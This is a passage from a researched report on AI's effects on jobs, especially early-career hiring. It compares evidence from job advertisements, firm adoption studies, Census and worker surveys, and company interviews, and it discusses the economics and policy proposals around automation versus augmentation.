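A September 2026 analysis by the Australian job-advertising company SEEK was more hopeful. Its chief economist, Blair Chapman, compared each occupation's automation and augmentation scores from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, with the share of its advertisements aimed at early-career workers. According to the Yarrawonga Chronicle, a local newspaper, that share rose by three percentage points for electronics engineers, who score 76% on augmentation and 34% on automation. It fell by 0.3 points for software programmers, the only one of the 15 largest non-routine cognitive occupations with an automation score above 60%. HCAMag's *Is AI reducing early-career roles in HR?* also reports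 increases for civil engineers (2.7 points) and for advertising and marketing professionals (1.2 points, despite an automation score of 54%). Human resources professionals, who score 68% on augmentation and 51% on automation, were an exception to the positive trend.

A rising share of advertisements for beginners doesn't necessarily mean more jobs for them. Suppose employers post 1,000 advertisements for an occupation and 10%, or 100, are for beginners. If the total then drops to 700 and the beginners' share rises to 13%, only 91 remain. Chapman similarly notes that employers may need fewer people overall if AI makes each worker more efficient. The fall of 0.3 points for programmers is also too small to be much evidence about automation, and engineers may have gained for reasons unrelated to AI.

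### Both modes in the same job

Sorting whole occupations into two groups also hides differences among the skills within them. In *Beyond the Binary*, a study from the Burning Glass Institute, a US research organisation, Sigelman, Francis and colleagues (2026) used millions of job advertisements to sort individual skills instead. Skills exposed to automation were 16% more likely than baseline skills to see demand fall, and skills exposed to augmentation were 7% more likely to see it rise. These percentages compare how likely demand was to change, not how much it changed. If demand fell for half of the baseline skills, for example, it would have fallen for about 58% of the automation-exposed ones.

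Sigelman and colleagues also find that the jobs with the most automation have the most augmentation. This is to be expected if both increase with exposure to AI, and it makes comparisons between "automated" and "augmented" occupations hard to interpret. For example, a project manager might leave meeting minutes to AI and use it to improve a budget, so the same advertisement loses one skill and gains another.

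Wang, Wei and Wang measure this kind of change using 9.4 million US job advertisements posted between January 2021 and June 2025. A language model extracted between three and ten tasks from each advertisement, and a second model judged each task's exposure much as Eloundou and colleagues did. Their exposure score gives double weight to tasks that need specialised skills, and half credit to tasks for which AI would need additional software. An advertisement for a senior technical consultant scores 0.87, and one for a junior shop assistant scores 0.07.

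The average exposure score fell after early 2022 and has since partly recovered. It can fall because firms advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they advertise. Suppose half of all advertisements are for programmers, with a score of 0.8, and half are for electricians, with a score of 0.2, so the average is 0.50. If programmers' share falls to 40%, the average drops to 0.44 because firms have changed who they hire. If the share stays at half but programmers' advertisements lose enough exposed tasks to score 0.7, the average drops to 0.45 because firms have redesigned the job.

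From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, the change in the mix of jobs accounts for 52% of the decline and the redesign of work within jobs for about 39%, with the rest coming from the two changes happening together. Among senior jobs, the change in mix accounts for 71%. Junior jobs changed in both ways, so beginners faced a different set of openings and different work within them.

Changes to the tasks listed in job advertisements reflect what a firm does more closely than occupation labels do. A firm that automates a task has less reason to mention it, while a worker who does the task with AI's help still needs to know about it. But this exposure score, like others, doesn't separate automation from augmentation, and employers may also drop a task like writing summaries because an AI assistant has made it trivial. The decline in exposure is evidence that employers are reorganising work, but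 only weak evidence that they are automating it.

### Firms that adopt generative AI

Unlike the studies above, which compare occupations, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms. It uses about 199 million job advertisements since 2021 and the online résumés of some 66 million US workers since 2015. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one advertisement for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to put generative AI into the firm's own work. To find these advertisements, they searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", which flagged about 603,000, and then used a language model to select the 131,845 that described an integrator.

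By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,000 firms in the sample, or 3.7%, were classed as adopters. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and employ 16% of the workers. The method misses firms whose staff use chatbots without any formal project. As a check, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched people's descriptions of their own jobs for AI terms and found that mentions rose much faster at adopters after ChatGPT's launch.

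Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower than at other firms. Senior employment at adopters had been growing faster for years and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors within the same firm also gives a gap of about 9%, so a general downturn at adopters is unlikely to explain the fall. The fall was concentrated in the junior occupations most exposed to AI.

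Junior employment fell mostly because adopters hired less, as in the payroll records. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than they would have if they had followed the other firms, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a drop in hiring of about 80%, but they seem to divide by the average for all firms, about five junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much bigger and make about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so their drop is closer to 25%. The smaller figure also fits the fall in employment better. A net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter comes to about 17 after six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 226 juniors at an average adopter.

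The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, before most firms in the adopter group had advertised for an integrator and when few could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, since not hiring someone is cheaper than laying them off later. If so, some of the loss came before firms had deployed AI for either automation or augmentation, and it may reverse if managers expected too much of AI. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead count from each firm's first integrator advertisement, junior employment starts to fall about two quarters later and is 8% lower after eight quarters, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

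They also find that, before 2022, adopters did not cut jobs more than other firms after an unexpected rise in interest rates. The firm-level comparison is less open to this objection than the occupation studies are, though adopters could still differ from other firms in ways that began to matter only in 2023.

None of this evidence measures whether firms use AI to automate work or to augment it. A firm counts as an adopter whether it recruits someone to build a drafting assistant for support staff or an AI that answers customers. A fall in the number of juniors doesn't show which one a firm is doing either. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's own theory, augmentation also reduces the number of juniors when the firm's output is fixed and it needs its tasks in roughly fixed proportions, because fewer people can then do the same work.

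The Anthropic Economic Index provides indirect evidence on whether AI automates or augments work. Across 387 occupations, automation makes up more than half of Claude use in the typically junior ones and 40% in the typically senior ones. So the same tool may automate juniors' work and augment seniors' work, which would explain why only juniors lost jobs. But the index covers Claude users in general, and nobody knows whether they resemble staff at the adopting firms.

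Hosseini and Lichtinger's best evidence on whether firms use AI to automate or augment work comes from the wording of advertisements at 1,000 firms. At adopters, tasks that AI can do became rarer in advertisements for juniors after ChatGPT's launch, but not in those for seniors in the same occupations. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks is about 15 to 17 percentage points, though the estimate is only marginally significant. This looks like automation of junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that senior tasks began to appear in junior advertisements, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate shift. The result counts slightly against the idea that automation raises the entry requirement, because in Xu and colleagues' model, better-qualified juniors take over some of the problems that juniors used to pass to experts.

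Adoption looks less harmful in Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found no link between junior jobs and employers' encouragement of AI. Their *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* also rules out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours, for both workers and workplaces, two years after ChatGPT's launch. Danish employers mostly absorbed AI by reorganising tasks. Juniors make up about 41% of staff at the American adopters, so a 9% loss of juniors would reduce total employment by nearly 4% if nothing else changed. An effect that large should have shown up in the Danish data on hours, unless more work for senior staff made up for it.

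Mason, Chen and Evans (2024) found in *AI Adoption and Firm Demand for Workers and Skills* that job advertisements grew faster at Australian firms adopting AI than at other firms of similar size, location and industry. MIT Sloan describes research on the United States from 2010 to 2023 in which AI reduced demand for highly exposed roles, while firms that used it became more productive and hired more people for other roles. Most of that period came before generative AI, however, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found that total job advertisements at adopting firms fell after 2022.

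### How far the labels can mislead

Except for the firm comparisons, these studies can't see how firms used AI, so they infer automation or augmentation from what AI could do in an occupation or with a skill. Potential and actual use can differ widely, even among people who do very similar work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that within most occupations and tasks where some workers use generative AI, fewer than half do.

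An example shows how this can distort the results in either direction. Suppose that automation cuts junior jobs by 10% at a firm that adopts it and augmentation adds 2%, as in the calculation at the start of this report, and that 40% of firms in every occupation adopt AI. Suppose also that 60% of adopters automate in occupations labelled as prone to automation, compared with 40% in those labelled as prone to augmentation, and that the rest augment. Junior employment then falls by 2.1% in the first group of occupations and 1.1% in the second. The two groups differ by about one percentage point, although automating and augmenting firms differ by 12.

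Suppose instead that adopters cut junior jobs by 10% whichever mode they use, but that 60% of firms adopt AI in automation-prone occupations and only 30% in augmentation-prone ones. Junior employment then falls by 6% in the first group and 3% in the second. This three-point gap is larger than the one when the mode mattered a great deal. Different adoption rates alone can therefore produce a gap between the two groups, and a small gap doesn't show that the mode is unimportant.

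Many employers presumably describe in their advertisements for AI integrators what the recruit will build. Researchers might be able to use that text to separate firms that want an assistant for their staff from firms that want an agent to do the work. So far Hosseini and Lichtinger have used it only to detect adoption.

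## Surveys and company cases

Surveys can ask firms and workers whether AI does a task or helps someone do it. The answers depend on who gives them, because a firm, a worker who uses AI and a worker whose task AI now does each see different parts of the change.

### What firms report

The largest source is a set of questions on AI that the US Census Bureau added to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly one in ten of those the Bureau contacted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses these answers to report that 18% of firms have adopted AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. The Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT.

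AI adoption has since grown only among firms with at least 20 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early May 2026, 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with about 20% of all firms. The rate was about 40% in the information sector, 34% in finance and insurance, and 14% in retail.

Three of the extra questions on the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) questionnaire concern deployment mode, and each covers the previous six months.

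| Subject | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) to do any of the following?" | Do "a task previously done by an employee"; "supplement or enhance" an employee's work on a task; do a new task that no employee did before; none of these |
| How much it replaces | "how many tasks previously done by employees" AI did instead | A small, moderate or large number |
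| Jobs | how using AI affected "this business's total employment" | An increase, a decrease or no change |

Firms could tick several answers to the first question, and only those that ticked the first answer saw the second. Among firms that reported any effect on tasks, 66% said AI only supplemented their employees' work. The Census economists add that 91% said AI supplemented that work, either as their only answer or alongside others.

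In the talk *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin (2026), a senior Census Bureau official, says that about one in four firms use AI to replace workers' tasks. Jarmin presumably means one in four firms that use AI, since only 18% of all firms do. Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71% replaced only a small number. If both figures are right, about 7% of firms that use AI have replaced a moderate or large number of tasks, or little more than 1% of all US firms.

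Effects on headcount are even rarer. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*, a trade-press article that also covers the Census paper, reports that about 5% of AI-using firms saw any change in employment, split almost evenly between increases and decreases. By comparison, 16% had replaced existing software or equipment with AI.

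These answers suggest that American firms mostly use AI to augment work rather than automate it, and that neither use has changed employment much. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, especially about beginners, because the questions don't cover several ways a job can disappear.

These percentages count each firm once, regardless of its size. If 980 of 1,000 firms have 10 employees each and the other 20 have 2,000 each, those 20 are 2% of firms but employ about 80% of the workers.

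The word "employee" also affects what the survey counts. A company that switches from an outside call centre to AI has not replaced a task done by an employee, and its own employment stays the same. If AI led a firm to hire five people instead of fifteen, not every manager would report that it had reduced employment. A support desk where AI-suggested replies let 80 people do the work of 100 has, by the Bureau's wording, supplemented its employees' work.

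The Census economists found that firms were more likely to report a fall in employment if they used AI in more business functions or invested more in reorganising around it. Firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were no more likely to report a fall, once the economists took the other two factors into account. The result is consistent with the claim that deployment matters more than adoption, since AI built into a firm's operations is more likely to automate work than a chatbot that staff consult, but it can't separate how firms use AI from how much they use it. A marketing department that drafts slogans with AI also counts as a business function using it, and firms with AI in ten functions have more AI as well as a different kind. The economists do not interpret the result as causal.

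Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years but output by only 0.8%. Their forecast of small job losses follows from this, because they don't expect customers to buy enough extra to keep everyone busy. Firms have become better at forecasting their use of AI, but predicting how many people to employ is probably harder. TechInformed reports a US government comparison in which just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

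### What workers report

Bick and colleagues survey about 5,000 US adults online each quarter and weight the results to match official statistics. The share of workers who said they use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. Surveys of executives give higher figures, but the gap narrows when the questions match. In Allen's comparison, the executive survey that put use of any kind of AI at 78% put use of generative AI at only 54%.

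To find out what people use generative AI for, Bick and colleagues show each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation. Workers select the tasks they do, then the ones generative AI regularly helps them with. Among nearly 14,000 workers, use was "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only about one occupation in six has a usage rate above 70%. No task has a rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks have one above 50%.

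Most of the variation in AI use is between people who do similar work. A worker's detailed occupation explains less than 18% of the differences in who uses AI. The task itself explains about 11% of the differences in whether a person uses AI for it, and adding age, sex, race and education raises that to only 13%. Knowing which individual is doing the task raises it to 44%, since some people use AI for nearly everything and others for almost nothing.

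Bick and colleagues think part of the reason is learning. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. But enthusiasts may both start earlier and use AI more, so Bick and colleagues predicted how much each worker would use AI on their other tasks from how often different people use it for those tasks. With this method, a rise of ten percentage points in use on a worker's other tasks goes with a rise of 5 to 7 points on the remaining task. The method works only if people within a broad occupational group don't choose jobs with AI-friendly tasks because they like AI, which seems doubtful for programmers, for example.

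Employers could also explain why some people use AI for everything. A person whose firm has bought licences and run training sessions will look like an enthusiast in these data. Bick and colleagues list the work environment among the possible causes but can't isolate its effect. It therefore remains unclear how much of the choice belongs to firms, though Xu and colleagues assume that it does.

Some of the lowest rates of generative AI use are in occupations where automation seems furthest along. Based on exposure scores, Bick and colleagues would expect 61% of customer service representatives to use it, but 30% do. The expected and actual rates are 52% and 18% for bank tellers, and 54% and 8% for receptionists. Bick and colleagues suggest rigid procedures, privacy rules and limited technical skills as reasons.

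Surveys may also miss automation because they ask whether workers use AI and which tasks it helps them with. If an AI answers calls before they reach the front desk, the receptionist will truthfully report not using it. Low reported use could therefore mean either that AI hasn't reached an occupation or that it is doing the work without the workers. Receptionists were among the most automated occupations in the first release of Anthropic's usage records, so the second possibility deserves more attention than it gets.

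### When one person's augmentation removes another's task

Suppose an analyst spends ten hours a week preparing sales figures for each of four managers. The managers then start preparing the figures themselves with a chatbot, which takes each of them two hours a week. All four are doing a task with AI's help, which is augmentation by any usual definition, but the analyst is left with no work.

A survey of workers would find four people augmented and nobody automated. If the analyst who used to prepare the sales figures lost their job, a survey of employed people would leave them out. If they moved to other work at the firm, the survey wouldn't ask about preparing sales figures because that would no longer be one of their tasks. The team experiments at Procter & Gamble and elsewhere also raised the possibility that one person with AI can stand in for two.

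Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) is unusual in covering the analyst's side. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. The questionnaire, published by Ipsos (2026), begins with the usual question about the worker's own tasks. The answers include doing the task without AI, "AI now does most or all of this task instead of me", and using AI for part of the task, which is the answer the four managers would choose.

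A later question asks which tasks AI now does, wholly or mostly, that the worker or their team once passed to "a contractor or coworker". The managers would choose data analysis. In the survey, 20% of workers named at least one task. Data analysis was the most common, at 7.1%, followed by reading work documents at 5.7% and maintaining records at 5.3%.

The 20% figure is high partly because it counts anyone who named at least one of ten tasks. The figures for individual tasks are similar to those for people's own work, where AI does most or all of the task for 10% of those who design computer systems and for fewer than 7% of those who do each of the other listed tasks. The usual question therefore seems to miss a lot of replacement, perhaps as much as it detects.

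The 20% is not a share of jobs, though, because all four managers would report the same lost task, and so might others on their teams. The survey also doesn't show whether a junior, a senior or a freelancer used to do the task, or whether that person now does something else. With a sample this size, the 20% could easily be off by two or three points.

Workers say they save time in 37% of cases when AI assists with part of a task and in 53% when it does most or all of the task. With both kinds of use, about one task in six now takes longer. Some of those may be tasks that a colleague used to do.

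Anthropic found that Claude users who delegate more to AI are also more optimistic about it. Its Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, links the answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of up to 20 of each person's recorded sessions. Users with a higher share of automated sessions expected AI to do more of their work within a year, and were more likely to expect it to improve their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. The difference hardly changes when Anthropic controls for how long people have used Claude, so early adopters' enthusiasm alone doesn't explain it.

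This seems to conflict with the payroll records, in which occupations with high automation ratios lost young workers, but the survey respondents are the people doing the delegating. Some of the work they give Claude would once have gone to someone else, and 27% said AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. The managers in the example would have good reason to be optimistic. Respondents also worried more about others than about themselves. While 10% thought they would likely lose their own job within a year, more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

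The sample differs greatly from the US workforce. About 30% of respondents work in computing, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% are managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% are women, and women automate less than men in similar occupations. Respondents who delegate heavily reported learning as much as everyone else, but people are poor judges of their own learning, and Anthropic acknowledges that the answers don't rule out skill loss.

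### What companies say in interviews

Interviews let companies explain what survey answers leave out. *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), an Anthropic study with the same title as Microsoft's, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around the AI. All of them are Anthropic customers, but their account matches the payroll records, which show that hiring fell and separations did not rise.

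The study discusses top-down automation separately from experiments started by staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds both routes. At some firms, workers use AI for their tasks although the firm has not formally adopted it. Other firms have adopted AI, but their workers don't use it for their tasks. A survey of workers would mostly miss the second kind of firm, where AI is more likely to be doing the work without them.

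## Why firms choose a mode, and proposals to change the choice

Managers deciding how to use AI weigh the wages it saves against the cost of checking its work and of its mistakes. Values from the worked example of Xu and colleagues' model roughly illustrate this trade-off. A worker needs one unit of time to handle a chat, 0.3 to check an answer the AI wrote, and 0.8 to redo a wrong one. If the AI gets 5% of chats wrong, automation with checking saves 66% of the labour, while an assistant that makes workers 25% more productive saves 20%. Leaving aside the price of the software, the assistant saves more only if checking takes over three quarters as long as doing the work. That may be common in law or research, where judging an argument can mean working through it again.

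The firm can also drop the checker. Suppose the AI errs on a share h of tasks, and an uncaught mistake costs L times as much as the labour for the task. Dropping the checker then pays if

h × L < 0.3 + 0.8h

If a wrong answer about a late parcel costs twice as much as handling the chat, the firm would let the AI answer alone at any error rate below 25%. If a missed contract clause costs 100 times as much as the review, the error rate has to be below about 0.3%. The same AI could therefore replace people at a support desk but still need supervision in a law firm.

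Managers can see the cost of wages more easily than the cost of mistakes. At Alibaba, chats that the AI finished alone took about half as long as similar chats with people, but customers rated them much lower. A firm that counted only the time saved would automate too much.

Taxes push in the same direction. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective US tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. If both rates are shares of what the firm pays, a worker who receives $100 costs the firm $134, while software that costs $100 to provide costs it $105. Software that cost $127 to provide would still be slightly cheaper than the worker. But many firms rent their AI, so part of the tax advantage goes to the seller, for its data centres, and reaches the customer only through lower prices.

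Augmentation also requires trained staff, whom competitors can hire away. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, cites an estimate that companies may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible human capital for each dollar they spend on machine learning.

### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by asking whether people could tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson argues that the goal of imitating humans still shapes what developers build, and that this is dangerous. Knowledge in a worker's head gives the worker bargaining power because no one else can own it. Once software has the same knowledge, its owner no longer needs the worker. A government could still share out the gains, but people no longer needed for production would have little power to stop it from reversing that decision, and they would be trapped because without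 power they have no way to improve their position.

Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, managers and policymakers all favour automation too much. Researchers know that copying a human ability is possible, since people already have it. Managers can replace one step of a process without redesigning the rest, and can easily measure the result. Many investors also like companies that grow without hiring. Policymakers tax wages more than capital. If two companies each make a billion dollars in profit and only one has employees, they pay the same corporate taxes, but the one with employees also pays payroll taxes.

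Automation may also create less value in the long run. Brynjolfsson imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated all of their work, from herding sheep to bloodletting. They would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours, because most of the value created since then comes from new goods and services. The example is persuasive over centuries, but less so for a support manager with an annual budget, who gains little from products that other firms will invent.

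Brynjolfsson's example of a better path is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of putting robot cashiers in existing shops. But Amazon also took customers from existing shops, and for those shops the change was hardly augmentation.

### Market failures

Acemoglu and colleagues ask why firms don't invest more in tools that extend what workers can do, if those tools are as productive as the researchers believe. The tools may be infeasible or less profitable than automation, or firms may expect AI that can do most human work to arrive soon and make such tools pointless. The researchers doubt that these reasons fully explain the lack of investment, and look for reasons why the market might fail.

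A firm can gain from automation that makes the economy as a whole poorer. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and could earn $25 elsewhere. If a machine does the same job for $30 an hour, the firm saves $10 but the worker loses $15, so together they are $5 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks in which workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Managers in conflict with a union may also automate to weaken it.

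This motive probably explains little of the decline in junior hiring. Experienced staff usually have more to lose by moving, so firms with this motive would automate their work first, but the payroll losses have been among beginners.

Developers have their own reasons to build automation. The leading AI companies already know how to make and sell it, and start-ups build on those companies' platforms and often hope to be bought by one of them. Tools for workers may take years to develop, while automation products are ready now. Acemoglu and colleagues call this path dependence, because past choices make similar ones more profitable. They also blame an ideology in computer science which holds that the field's highest goal is to build machines that can surpass people at everything.

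Acemoglu and colleagues offer little direct evidence that the market undersupplies tools for workers. They describe their view as an informal assessment and say that no authoritative estimates exist. Most firms that reported effects on tasks told the Census Bureau that AI only supplemented their employees' work, so assistants don't seem to be in short supply. But Acemoglu and colleagues most want technology that creates new tasks, rather than assistants that speed up old ones.

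Firms may have a choice even when the technology is the same. In the Conversations with Tyler podcast interview *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu says that when carmakers introduced robots, those in Japan, South Korea and to some extent Germany redesigned jobs to create new tasks, but American carmakers didn't.

### Nine policy directions

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policy directions. Tadepalli sorts them into those that change the technology and those that change the market incentives for automation. The direction on government expertise fits neither group, since it would mainly help officials carry out the others.

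| Direction | What governments would do | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to favour AI that supports nurses and teachers | Technology |
| Research grants | Fund research on how people and AI can make good decisions together | Technology |
| Prizes | Reward the best results instead of buying to a fixed specification | Technology |
| Government expertise | Set up a group of AI specialists to advise agencies | Supports the rest |
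| Tax | Tax hiring and training no more heavily than equipment and software | Incentives |
| Antitrust | Scrutinise mergers and predatory pricing by dominant AI firms | Incentives |
| Worker voice | Give workers and unions a say in how firms develop and deploy AI | Incentives |
| Protection of expertise | Give workers more control over AI trained on their work | Incentives |
| Licensing reform | Let people with better tools do work now reserved for other professions | Incentives |

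Some of these policies could backfire. If managers automate partly to escape unions, stronger unions would give them more reason to automate, but would also give workers more power to resist. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* nevertheless puts collective bargaining first, on the grounds that institutions shape how firms implement AI.

### From a rule to a firm's decision

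The tax proposal has the clearest effect on a manager's decision. In the example above, suppose the government cut the tax on labour to 5%, so a worker who receives $100 costs the firm $105 instead of $134. Software would then be cheaper than the worker only if it cost less than $100 to provide, down from $127. Work that software can do for between $100 and $127 would stay with people.

The reform would not affect a task that AI does for $10, so it matters less as AI gets cheaper. If the government equalised the rates by raising the tax on software, the price of a drafting assistant would rise along with that of an AI that answers customers. Lowering the tax on wages instead would not change the assistant's price.

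The evidence for this policy is a 2020 paper in which Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate US tax rates since 1980 and use a model to find better ones. According to the MIT Stone Center, they argue that the tax code has led firms to automate work in which machines have little or no advantage. The paper is older than ChatGPT, so it can't show whether a tax change would move firms from automation to augmentation with generative AI.

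Public purchasing would affect hospitals and clinics through their income. US government insurance programmes paid 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that these programmes could set payment rates for care by nurse practitioners and other non-physicians who use AI tools. If a clinic earned a fee when a nurse practitioner diagnosed a patient with AI's help, and nothing when the AI did it alone, the clinic would have a strong reason to buy AI that assists its staff.

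There is good evidence that public money can change what hospitals buy. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered them financial incentives to adopt electronic health records and penalised those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. But the Act raised adoption of a technology, and a policy on mode also has to influence how staff use it. A clinic could meet the policy's conditions and still give each nurse twice as many patients, so the number of nurses would depend on demand for care.

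### Is the goal well defined?

The economist Joshua Gans argues that Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of "pro-worker" technology contradicts itself. They want tools that make expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives it to more people makes it less scarce. Education does the same, as when literacy lost its premium once schools taught everyone to read and write, yet few people think universal schooling was bad for workers.

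Gans also asks which cost the market leaves out. Economists could justify action on fossil fuels because fuel prices didn't include the damage from pollution. Gans accepts that Acemoglu and colleagues spend some time on this question but sees no clear connection between their answer and the nine policies, which he calls "a laundry list of unobjectionable policies".

This criticism is fair for much of the list. It is less convincing for tax, where the distortion is easy to identify, and for training, where competitors get some of the benefit without paying. The comparison with education matters most for beginners, because Acemoglu and colleagues rank a tool that opens a job to less knowledgeable people below one that creates new and scarce expertise.

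Tadepalli objects that no one can certify a tool as good for workers before seeing how firms use it. Tadepalli's example is More Like This, a search tool that the US Patent and Trademark Office began to introduce in 2021. Patent examiners look for earlier inventions that resemble a new application. They used to search by exact terms and could spend a day on thousands of documents. The tool suggests documents similar to one the examiner has marked as relevant, even if the wording differs.

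Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively classify the examiners' software as pro-worker because examiners can spend more time on judgement and make deeper comparisons. They add that if it only speeds up existing work, it "may simply save labor". The same software could have either effect, so a grant committee could not know which one it was funding.

Another example from Acemoglu and colleagues strengthens the objection. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, prompts them through their tasks and checks the results, and is meant to support their independence. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps use nearly the same technology, and they can't say whether employers will end up using the assistant to monitor workers as Amazon does with Flex.

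In the podcast, Acemoglu rejects having a regulator decide which AI is good for workers and allow only that. He wants to change what technology companies aspire to build, with public policy in a supporting role. He also defines pro-worker AI more simply, as AI that lets workers do new or more sophisticated things. Under this definition, workers' expertise no longer has to become more valuable. That avoids Gans's contradiction, but it also means that pro-worker AI might not raise workers' pay.

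Brynjolfsson acknowledged in 2022 that it can be hard to tell in practice whether a technology replaces workers or complements them. He therefore prefers broad tax and training incentives to rules about particular technologies, since firms can then find out what works. Under this approach nobody has to certify tools, but someone still has to choose among proposals for grants and prizes.

Tadepalli considers the incentive policies coherent but calls them redistribution. That label seems too narrow for tax reform. If the tax code makes firms use a machine that costs more to provide than the worker it replaces, correcting the code would reduce waste as well as shift income to workers.

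### Laws that aim at the mode

A law can also regulate how employers use AI without evaluating the tool itself. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several such laws. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that one prevents California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and another requires public school employees and contractors to be human. A third keeps clinical decisions with licensed health workers. The state also limited the use of AI in legal practice, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*.

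The "No Robo Bosses Act" covers employers more generally. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, write that it bars employers from disciplining or dismissing a worker based solely on an automated system. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person has to corroborate the result, and the worker can ask which data it used. They describe the ban as the first in any US state.

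This protects people from automated managers, but not from automation of their own work. A company could still replace its support staff with AI as long as a person made the decision to dismiss them. The health-care law keeps clinical decisions with people but doesn't limit how many patients each person must handle. The rules for universities and schools protect jobs more directly, but they apply to public employers. None of these rules stops a private company from automating the work of its junior accountants.

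In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), the two economists disagree about limits on AI use more generally. Acemoglu argues that democratic institutions should decide the direction of a technology this important. Gans objects that restricting its use would block experiments and leave discovery to a few. He was writing about safety, but his point applies to rules on mode too, since a school that isn't allowed to replace a teacher with AI can't find out whether doing so would have worked. For schools, such a rule may well be worth having anyway.

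Federal proposals mostly concern AI in general. *A Pro-Worker AI Agenda* (Frazier, 2025) recalls Vice President JD Vance's promise in February 2025 that AI would make American workers more productive, but his speech did not oblige employers to do anything. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a bill that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure use, and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure and care. The tax would apply to both automation and augmentation, though it would probably be higher for an agent that works for hours than for an assistant that drafts a reply.

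Another bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). A bill offering tax credits for training and hiring comes closer to affecting whether firms automate or augment, because the credits would offset part of a firm's loss when a trained worker leaves (ABC7 San Francisco, *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce*, 2026).

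### Whether augmentation lasts

Policies that favour augmentation may have only a temporary effect if firms use it as a step towards automation. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI will more often work better as a collaborator, because an automated system has to be almost flawless, while an assistant can make many more errors and still be useful if an expert is there to catch them. They also think AI that outperforms people at most work is still distant.

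The argument depends on error rates, which fall as models improve. In the contract example, the firm keeps a checker if the AI errs on 1% of reviews but not if it errs on 0.2%. Longer tasks are harder to automate because errors accumulate. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct itself, it completes ten steps without a mistake 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 99% of the time. A firm that had a person check every step might then have someone check only the final result, and later have no one check at all.

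Acemoglu says in the podcast that models have advanced faster than he expected in 2023 and 2024, while applications built on them have developed slowly. He adds that agents make the future more uncertain and might speed up the development of those applications.

Programming seems to be shifting from augmentation to automation, since developers who once accepted suggestions line by line now delegate whole tasks. Alibaba's support desk is a less clear case because the company gave its workers both systems.

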